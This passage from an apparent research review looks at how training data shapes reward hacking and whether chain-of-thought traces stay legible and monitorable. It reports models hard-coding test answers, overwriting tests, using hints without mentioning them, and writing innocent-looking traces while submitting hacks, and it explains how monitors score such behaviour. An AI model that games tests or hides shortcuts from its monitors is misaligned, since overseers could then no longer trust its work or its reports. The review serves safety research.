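where $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The student therefore moves towards the copy that saw the whole argument and away from the one that saw only the results.

Fine-tuning directly on the expert solutions made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at new problems, although it did very well on the problems it had trained on. Training on STaR-style hinted traces also made it worse. DAIL raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31%. A reasoning model trained with DAIL could match its original performance with about half as many tokens.

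The process can remove some of the hesitation that helps a model catch its mistakes. When Mendes and colleagues let the copy that saw the solution write the whole trace, a reasoning model corrected itself less often and sometimes mentioned the solution it was supposed to be finding. The token-by-token method is meant to limit both problems.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how severe this loss can be. They counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", in traces from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model used these words 182.5 times per response without help. When it could see a full solution, including the reasoning, it used them 8.8 times, and its responses were about a seventh as long. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 traces written with the solution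 visible, all with correct answers, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead trained it on 800 traces written without help, it scored 51.0%.

The solutions in that experiment came from a model and included its full reasoning, so they gave more guidance than most human write-ups would. When the model saw only the short final write-up, it still used 159.8 words of doubt per response. Rewriting a terse human solution might therefore remove much less of the expressed doubt.

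Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a similar benefit from staying close to the student's style. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, a model got every answer right when shown an expert's example, compared with 42% without one. Its responses with the example also stayed closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than those of a model fine-tuned directly on the examples (1.26).

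A human solution rewritten by a model is only partly human-written, since the method is the person's but the wording is the model's. It might combine the advantages of both sources, because the method comes from outside the training loop and the text is easy for a model to learn from. None of these studies measured whether training on such solutions leads to less hacking.

### Human data that models wrote

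Developers who pay for human-written text may receive model-generated text instead. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers rely on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research subjects, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

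These figures measure how many people use models, not how much of the text models write, and they may not apply to experts writing maths solutions. But contamination on this scale could considerably increase the amount of supposedly human text a developer needs. In the simple model with $r = 2$, human text has to make up half of the data to stop hacking from growing. If models wrote 34% of the supposedly human text, and that portion contained hacks at the same rate as the rest of the data, supposedly human text would have to make up 76% of the dataset to give the same protection. Text from before the spread of chatbots avoids this problem, but it won't cover new tasks.

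### Whether content matters more than authorship

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the text that increased reward hacking and the text that reduced it. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had the model write two large sets of documents, one set in a fictional world where Claude always hacks its rewards when it can and the other in a world where it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, and both sets used words related to it about equally often.

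The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to hack, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications:

| Model | Before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

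The pattern did not hold for every model, as one did not hack more after the first set and another did not hack less after the second. More serious hacking stayed rare. After light training on answer format, the Haiku model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of coding tasks if it had read the documents in which Claude hacks, and in 0.02% if it had read neither set. More realistic training afterwards removed nearly all of these attempts, but milder effects sometimes persisted.

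Both sets of documents had the same author, so authorship cannot explain the difference. Adding more model-written text reduced hacking when the content was right, so training on such text does not always increase hacking. But the experiment used around 100 million tokens of documents about Claude, which is far more concentrated than ordinary training data. It also used descriptions rather than reasoning traces, and had no human-written documents for comparison.

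Training text meant to prevent misalignment can make it worse. In *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They hoped this would stop the model from becoming more broadly misaligned if it later learned to hack. Instead, it ended up more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. It also learned to hack faster and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking within 10 to 15 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers point out that the documents explained the hacks and expressed approval of them. People also write about reward hacking online, so human-written text could plausibly teach the same things.

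The quality of the grader can also greatly affect reward hacking when the source of the text stays the same. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI trained two copies of a model from its o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. The copy with a weak grader ended up hacking about 80% of the time, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never tried.

### The missing experiment

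Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the share of human-written reasoning and measures hacking. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) varied the share of human-written data in training sets of a fixed size. Fully synthetic data gave worse results than the same amount of human data, and replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably helped. But the tasks were fact-checking and question answering, and the study measured only how well the models did them.

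Countdown-Code would be a good place to run the full experiment because it counts hacks exactly and its puzzles are easy enough for people to solve. Researchers could collect human and model solutions to the same 2,000 puzzles and train student models on different mixes of the two. Some mixes would contain no hacks and others would contain 5% hacks, to separate the effect of who wrote the solutions from the effect of the hacks. Training on human solutions paraphrased by a model would show whether style matters.

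The students would also need similar accuracy before reinforcement learning began. Otherwise, a student that had learned less from human solutions might hack more simply because its honest attempts kept failing.

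## Whether reasoning stays readable as human text recedes

Even if human-written text doesn't lower the hacking rate, it might still protect developers by teaching models to write in language that people can read. Someone who can follow a trace has a chance of noticing a hack in it, although a readable trace can still mislead.

### Why traces start out readable

Models pretrain largely on human text, so readable steps are the most likely to lead to a right answer, and reward then strengthens them. After "8 dozen cookies, which is", a model gives a high probability to "96" because that is how people finish such a sentence. Human text gives it no such guidance after a string of invented symbols. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues apply the same logic to hacks in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A model is more likely to skip some tests if it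 has just written that the task seems hard and that it will try to skip them.

This explains only the starting point. A reward for final answers doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is understandable, so it won't correct a model that starts using a word oddly but still answers correctly. Developers also have a reason to push for shorter reasoning, because every token costs money. Baker and colleagues had not found this to be a problem but were watching for it.

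### How far reward lets language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the worry into mathematical form. They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $P$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that people and the model give to each combination of trace and answer, and $D$ is the KL divergence. They prove that training on answer rewards alone permits unlimited drift, while fine-tuning on examples from a fixed source keeps drift below some finite bound.

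The bound could be enormous, and it doesn't require human examples. Fine-tuning pulls a model towards whatever text it trains on, so training on unreadable machine traces would pull it towards unreadable writing.

They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they suggest that developers therefore can't make traces more monitorable at the frontier without losing performance. That seems too strong, because their definition of drift counts the answers as well as the traces. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time. A model that gets it right 99.9% of the time has a drift of at least 0.37 from its answers alone, and at 99.9999% the minimum is 1.06. Drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even if every trace is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, a model that pairs human-like traces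 with right answers must have changed what the traces mean. But the model could instead be writing clear, correct arguments that people hadn't thought of. They have not yet tested the theorem in experiments.

They did test whether reinforcement learning makes traces harder to follow than training on human solutions does. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on the dataset's written solutions, with five runs of each. To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the answer it was heading for, without showing them the question. A reader who sees "Sharing 96 among 16 people" can guess 6, for example. In the last column, a negative number means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow:

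| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on human solutions | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The pattern held when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of each model with similar accuracy. They attribute the drift in language to models having to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its first answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve them. But the study compared only three models, so something else about Qwen could be responsible. The readers were also small models, with a billion parameters or fewer, and may have already been familiar with GSM8K's style of solution. And the test can't easily distinguish strange language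 from bad reasoning. In one trace, Llama confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog, which could be an ordinary reasoning mistake.

Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning also had more trouble following traces from other runs of the same training than the fine-tuned models did. The reasoning seems to have drifted differently in each run, so a monitor trained the same way as the model it watches may be no better at following that model's reasoning.

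One remedy is to make the reward depend partly on whether another model can follow the reasoning. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a weaker model with fixed parameters can take over partway through a reasoning trace. If it can't follow the reasoning, the attempt is more likely to fail. The stronger model's wording stayed closer to the weaker model's than under ordinary GRPO, and the stronger model more often used phrases that connect one step to the next.

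### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek's two models are the best-known comparison between training with and without readable examples. R1-Zero, trained without them, sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a trace. R1 first learned from a few thousand of R1-Zero's traces, which people and another model had restyled to make them readable.

DeepSeek filtered out traces that mixed languages and told V3, the general chat model it used for rewriting, to translate each trace into the language of the question. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, DeepSeek restyled the traces mainly to make the product pleasant to use. The curated traces reason in the first person, and R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

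The curated examples alone did not prevent language mixing. When DeepSeek gave a seven-billion-parameter model the same examples and then trained it by reinforcement learning, the model's traces mixed languages more and more. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. If 20 of the 200 words in a trace for an English question are Chinese, the trace earns 0.9 on top of the reward for the answer. With this reward, the model's language stayed consistent. Its maths scores were about the same as without the reward, and its coding scores were slightly lower.

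This reward's effect depends on how well the model is doing on a problem. If all 16 attempts are right and half of them are one-tenth Chinese, the totals are 2.0 and 1.9, and GRPO turns that small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. When some attempts fail, the difference between right and wrong answers outweighs the difference in language. The reward therefore affects training most on problems the model has already mastered, and probably least on the hard ones where Sullivan and Koller would expect the most drift.

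R1 learned from the readable traces without ending up worse at maths than R1-Zero. Right after this fine-tuning, it scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. After the remaining stages of training, R1 scored 79.8%. Several of R1's training stages were not part of R1-Zero's training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability on maths performance.

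Mixed languages are also weak evidence that a model's reasoning no longer resembles human writing. DeepSeek pretrained the base model mostly on Chinese and English text, and suspects that this caused the mixing. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too. The consistency reward measures only one aspect of legibility, since a trace of English words in a meaningless order would get the maximum reward.

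### Pressure to be brief

DeepSeek V3.2, a later model, was trained with a penalty for long traces as well as a language-consistency reward. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines the model's traces on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The traces begin in nearly complete sentences, but later the model drops verbs and the spaces after commas, and shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

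The model's shorthand can take more tokens than ordinary words, which is evidence against it being the start of a private, compressed language. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The essay argues that the model is imitating people's hurried notes, whether or not this saves tokens. In its occasional Chinese, the model also wrote a phrase meaning "also don't know" with a wrong final character that is pronounced the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound.

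If the essay is right, brevity pushes models towards writing like human notes rather than away from human text. That is only partly reassuring, because other people's notes can be very hard to read, as several commenters on the essay pointed out.

### The dispute over illegible traces

In 2025, Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to show that illegible reasoning was already widespread. The models included R1, R1-Zero, the smaller models distilled from R1, and Alibaba's QwQ. R1 answered 100 hard science questions three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed, and GPT-4o gave higher scores to traces that were harder to follow. R1 averaged 4.30 and R1-Zero 4.59. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose also found that removing the illegible parts made answers considerably worse, which suggests that the models made some use of text that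 people couldn't follow.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found R1's scores surprising and ran the test again, using Jose's code but a different company to host the model. *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited* reports the results:

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
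| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

Of the 60 original traces that scored 7 or more, 42 ended in a wrong answer. On the questions that had produced the worst traces, the model was wrong 78% of the time on the original host and 48% of the time on the new one. The most likely explanation is that the original host was running the model badly, which caused both the gibberish and the extra mistakes.

Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. But Jose also pointed out that gibberish could help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help it more. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, the legibility of a trace had very little overall correlation with whether its answer was right. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible traces in open models, and warns about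 the limits of using language models to judge them.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported much better scores in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate traces from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow and entirely in the user's language). Five reasoning models averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum score. R1 scored 99.2%, losing some marks for occasional switches to Chinese. No trace from any model scored below 2.

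However, Emmons and colleagues rated only traces that led to right answers. The same rule would have removed most of the worst traces from Jose's data. A trace with a high score can also be incomplete. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a trace can make sense line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. Emmons and colleagues measured completeness separately, and the five models scored between 95.3% and 99.4%.

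The strangest traces come from OpenAI models such as o3, which wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* cite research in which o3 used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. They also cite a test in which 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

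Commenters disagree about why o3's reasoning traces read so oddly. One, who helped study the traces, says that the repeated nonsense words came mostly from safety training applied after reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning more subtly changed what words meant. Others reply that models from many other developers, some of them more capable than o3, write in much more ordinary English, so the oddity may come from how OpenAI trained o3. Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know which developers trained their models' traces to be readable.

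If one model's traces help to train the next, both odd wording and readability could carry over. One commenter guesses that this is why some GPT-5 models share o3's vocabulary. According to another commenter, Anthropic has said that from Claude 4.5 onwards it stopped directly supervising traces during reinforcement learning, but still began by fine-tuning on traces from earlier models. The newer models' clear English may therefore come partly from those earlier traces. These models are not a clean test of whether traces stay readable without supervision, because Anthropic also accidentally showed some traces to the graders during training.

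### When agents train on each other

The closest direct tests of mixing human language with machine-generated language come from older research on small agents that play communication games. A speaker describes something to a listener, and both earn a reward if the listener understands. They can succeed with a code that nobody else knows, so their language tends to drift. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues in which the meanings of words shifted. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, distinguishes changes in structure, changes in meaning, and cases where speaker and listener agree on an interpretation that a person would not share. Researchers have tried to limit drift with iterated learning, in which new agents learn the language from earlier ones.

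Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, varied how many examples of the target language the agents saw, and when. In one game, the speaker used six words of an artificial language to describe an object with six properties. In the other, the speaker described a photo using a vocabulary of 100 English words, and the listener had to pick that photo out of ten. The researchers then tested how well the listener understood an expert speaker of the target language.

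Starting with the examples worked better than starting with self-play. Agents that started with self-play had to unlearn the code they had invented, and later examples corrected individual words without fixing the whole system. Even agents given a set of invented languages with exactly the right structure needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy in the object game.

The researchers also varied the number of human captions, training groups of 50 agents on either 1,000 or 10,000 before self-play, then distilling each group into a single agent. Both distilled agents understood speakers from their own group, but the one from the 10,000-caption group understood English much better.

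In the photo game, however, agents that learned from captions and then only played with each other did much worse than agents that kept alternating between the two. Each round of self-play usually reduced the alternating agents' understanding of English, but the next round of captions more than made up for the loss.

These agents were trained from scratch, and Lowe and colleagues say they did not consider pretraining on large text corpora. A large language model is first trained on trillions of tokens, so it has far more human language to lose. It also writes its traces for itself and has no partner to agree on a code with, though it could still adapt to its own odd wording. The numerical results from the games therefore don't apply to language models, but the pattern looks similar. The seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also started with readable examples and drifted when trained on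 reward alone. DeepSeek's recipe for R1 also alternates training methods, with a round of fine-tuning on filtered, readable traces between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

Models wrote most of the text that DeepSeek used to make R1's reasoning readable again, so the share of readable text may matter more than the share written by people. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote many of the maths solutions in K2-Horizon's corpus, scored 99.7% for legibility in Emmons and colleagues' test. Training on such text need not make the next model's reasoning harder to read. The risk is greater when a developer filters traces only by their answers, because garbled reasoning that reaches a right answer then goes into the next model's training data.

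## Whether written reasoning still reveals shortcuts

A model that hard-codes the three test answers for the median function can still write, in clear English, that it will sort the list and return the middle value. Such a trace gives a reader no reason for suspicion, whereas an illegible one at least would. Training on human text could therefore keep traces readable without helping anyone catch hacks.

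### How often traces mention the shortcut

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers Beth's cookie problem unaided and gets 6. It then sees the same problem with a note saying the answer is 7. If it now answers 7, the note has changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention the note.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. They also trained a model with reinforcement learning in six environments that rewarded a wrong answer and hinted at it in the prompt. The model learned to use the hint in more than 99% of attempts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of them.

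These figures are probably worse than they would be for harder hacks, such as finding and editing a test file, because following a hint takes no planning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes newer figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the traces as well as the answers. The share of hacks not mentioned in the traces rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

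Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the first run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, while the number mentioned in traces fell from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the hacks mentioned in traces would have seen hacking decline while it was rising. Any measurement of reward-hacking drift that relies on reading traces can have this error.

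### Scoring the reader as well as the trace

Counting mentions ignores false alarms. A monitor (a person or model that reads traces) could catch every hack by flagging every attempt, which would be useless. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, introduced a score that penalises both kinds of mistake, g-mean squared:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

The score is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of hacks the monitor flags, multiplied by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of honest attempts it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of hacks and leaves alone 90% of honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags a random share $q$ of attempts scores $q(1-q)$, which is never more than 0.25.

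The score doesn't depend on how common hacks are, which makes models easier to compare but can make a monitor look more useful than it is in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts are hacks. The monitor that scores 0.72 flags 80 of them, along with 990 honest attempts, so only about 7% of the attempts it flags are hacks.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of three kinds. Some change the prompt, for example by planting a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell why the answer changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the output, such as whether it is a hack. OpenAI released data and code for many of these tests in April 2026 so that other developers could report the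 same metrics.

Most leading models of 2025 were fairly monitorable on these tests. Monitors that read the reasoning traces did much better than those that read only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. The exception was a test of whether models go along with a user's moral judgement, where scores were very low. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make traces steadily less informative, but two runs from one company can't show that it is generally harmless.

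### What the mix of training tasks changes

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) is the most direct test of how training data affects monitorability. Earlier studies had found that reasoning traces become more faithful early in reinforcement learning although nothing rewards faithfulness, hence the "free gift". Xiong and colleagues asked whether this improvement depends on the training data.

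They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and format. Different runs used maths, code, science, or instruction following, in which the model has to satisfy checkable constraints on its response. Two more runs mixed the tasks, one with all four kinds and one without instruction following. Each run lasted 800 steps. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then read traces from a range of tests, most with planted hints. The researchers left out any test where the hint changed fewer than 5% of answers.

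The table gives the change in g-mean squared, averaged over both models and several of the tests. The early figure is the change from the original model to the best result in the first 300 steps. The late figure is any further gain over that result.

| Training tasks | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
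| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Every kind of data brought an early gain, but most of the gains then stalled. Taking the best of several noisy measurements slightly exaggerates the early gains in every row, so it can't easily explain the differences between rows. Training on science gave the least benefit. It made Qwen3-4B's traces slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on code.

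Variety and instruction following both seem to help. The researchers also tried adding instruction following at the end, with 600 steps on the other three kinds of task and then 600 on instruction following alone. These are the highest average scores that each model reached:

| Training tasks | Qwen3-4B | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
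| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All four kinds together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Instruction following last | 0.639 | 0.566 |

For the smaller model, instruction following alone did worse than the mixture without it, so the value of instruction following evidently depends on what else the model has learned. The runs in the last row also trained for 400 more steps than the others. Gains late in training were small elsewhere, so the extra steps probably explain only part of the lead.

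A developer can't assume that a more capable model will be easier to monitor. Across checkpoints, test performance correlated only weakly with monitorability, positively in some subjects and negatively in others. Training the smaller model only on instruction following raised its monitorability but made it considerably worse at other tasks. The training itself helped, but how well a model followed instructions didn't predict its monitorability.

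### Why the gains may be less than they seem

Xiong and colleagues looked inside the models for causes of more monitorable reasoning. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning makes outputs less varied, since a model that settles into a few regular ways of reasoning may be easier to read. Checkpoints with lower entropy, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on fewer continuations, generally had more monitorable traces. On a set of medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82 for the smaller model.

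The other candidate is attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In more monitorable checkpoints, both the reasoning and the answer gave more weight to the prompt, but the answer gave less weight to the reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with higher monitorability, because a trace should be informative if the answer depends on it. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". The hint is in the prompt, so a model that gives the prompt more weight may mention the hint more often without relying on its trace any more than before.

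To check, they used a test that changes the trace instead of the prompt. In Beth's problem, a researcher would replace the last line of a finished trace with "gives 7 each" and see whether the answer changes from 6 to 7. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on the hint tests usually did well on this one too. For the smaller model, the two kinds of test agreed in maths but less reliably elsewhere. The gains therefore seem at least partly real in Qwen3-4B, though attention patterns alone can't show what caused them.

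The difficulty of the training problems mattered more than most of the differences between subjects. The average score was 0.39 when the researchers trained the smaller model on maths problems it usually solved, 0.21 when they used problems it usually failed, and 0.36 when they used a mixture. On maths tests, the score was 0.45 after training on the easy problems and 0.06 after training on the hard ones. Because hacks also gain most on hard problems, a developer who moves to harder problems each round could speed up hacking and lose much of the early improvement in monitorability.

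Harder test questions also gave less monitorable traces. If a model can't solve a problem but a hint gives it the answer, it has little to work out in writing. The result is consistent with the argument by Korbak and colleagues that hard problems force a model to reason in its trace, because that argument applies only when the misbehaviour itself is hard.

The evidence on length is less clear. When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports a similar pattern. As a penalty shortened the traces of Qwen3-4B and another small model, the traces mentioned the use of hints more often, even when compared at equal length. OpenAI, by contrast, found that longer reasoning made traces easier to monitor. These findings can all be right, because OpenAI varied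 how long a finished model reasoned, while the other two studies varied the length that training allowed or rewarded. A concise trace may also mention a hint but leave out steps that a different monitor would need.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* varied the type of task but not who wrote the reasoning. Both models had already learned from long machine-written traces, and the reinforcement learning added no human-written ones. The study shows that the composition of training data can change monitorability substantially, by about 0.09 for Qwen3-4B when instruction following was included. It does not estimate the effect of replacing machine-written traces with human-written ones.

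### How far a model can control its trace

OpenAI has studied model-generated data more directly, but with a different measure, chain-of-thought controllability, which is how far a model can change the form or content of its trace on request. Its March 2026 paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, introduced a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a benchmark question with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

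Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on controllability, the ability to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. Their traces often included remarks that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't keep capital letters out of its reasoning may also have trouble keeping out evidence of a hack. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. Controllability fell more than tenfold in a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on maths.

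OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) points the other way, finding that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability. For the argument about hidden shortcuts, this is the closest thing to direct evidence that training on model-generated data affects how far a reasoning trace can be trusted.

The March and November findings are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning varies between settings. The Olmo model trained on maths, where nothing rewarded it for following instructions about its reasoning, so it could easily have lost that ability through lack of use. A model that trains on a broad set of tasks, or on traces that already follow a prescribed style, gets more practice at controlling what it writes. This explanation is a guess, but it would also account for the effect of model-generated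 data.

The low scores in March also didn't apply to every developer. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its traces than OpenAI's models, and in October 2026 it still scored higher than any current model. Nobody noticed when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

Controllability is an imperfect proxy for monitorability because it measures what a model can do when asked, whereas monitorability depends on what the model does without being asked. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues note in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) that Google found Gemini 4 Argon generally reasons openly but can leave information out when told to. Such a model could score high on controllability and still be easy to monitor in ordinary use. A model can also score low on controllability and be hard to monitor, since it needs no control over its reasoning to omit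 a shortcut it never needed to write down. The models in Anthropic's experiments rarely mentioned the hints they used, even though nobody had asked them to hide anything.

The instructions in the test also mostly concern style, and models can control some features of a trace better than others. There may also be a conflict with the results of Xiong and colleagues, who found that training on instruction following made traces more monitorable. Controllability is a form of instruction following, so the same data might raise both, and a rise in controllability would then be a misleading warning sign. They did not measure controllability, so this remains open.

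### Hacks that need no written reasoning

The November study also looked at a second proxy, how well a model can solve problems with no written reasoning. This proxy is more directly relevant to simple hacks like the median function, which a model can carry out without written planning.

OpenAI found that this ability improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better pretrained model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the same link. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Based on both proxies, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

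If better prediction is the main cause, training on more human-written reasoning would do little to stop it, because the model could still find simple hacks unaided.

The problem appears in a released model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that monitoring by reading traces is substantially less effective for Astra than for the earlier model Sol. Astra is much better than Sol both at working without a trace and at controlling the trace it writes. OpenAI attributes the change to greater capability and rules out Astra's architecture and direct training pressure on its traces as causes. The commentary objects that OpenAI left out another possible cause, changes in the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning. People presumably wrote much of that text, so if it did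 contribute to the change, human-written data is part of the problem.

The trend also appears outside one developer's tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### A penalty that kept traces innocent

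In experiments with Olmo models at UK AISI, reasoning traces were less faithful when the KL penalty was stronger. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, so one might have expected it to protect the traces.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers gave models programming problems that they could almost never solve, in an environment with three loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and included instructions not to use them and to make the reasoning match the output. The models learned to hack anyway. The paper first reported a difference between two runs of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. Without a penalty, the traces usually described the hack. With a penalty of strength 0.02, the model reasoned about solving the problem properly and then submitted a hack. The researchers saw the same pattern in a seven-billion-parameter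 Olmo model, but they were cautious because they had so few runs.

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI repeated the comparison with three runs of the larger Olmo model for each setting and still found the difference. They also tried Qwen2.5-32B, and about 70% of its traces were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all were with it. The penalty therefore makes unfaithful traces more common but can't be their only cause.

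The arithmetic of the penalty suggests why it has this effect. It works like a small additional reward for each token,

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_0(\text{token})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the current model, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would announce a hack in one trace in 1,000, and the trained model does so in half of its traces. The announcement costs 0.02 × log 500, or about 0.12. Passing the tests earns 4, so the penalty is far too weak to stop the hack. But the hack passes whether or not the trace announces it, so the 0.12 is the only difference between the two traces, and training gradually favours the innocent one. If the model had to reason in writing to find the hack, the announcement would be worth its cost.

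Further experiments support this account. When the researchers applied the penalty to the final code but not the reasoning, the rate of unfaithful traces roughly halved. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for unfaithful traces, small compared with the reward of 4 for passing the tests, made nearly all traces faithful. However, the same kind of model judged faithfulness in both training and evaluation, so some of that improvement could reflect learning to satisfy the judge.

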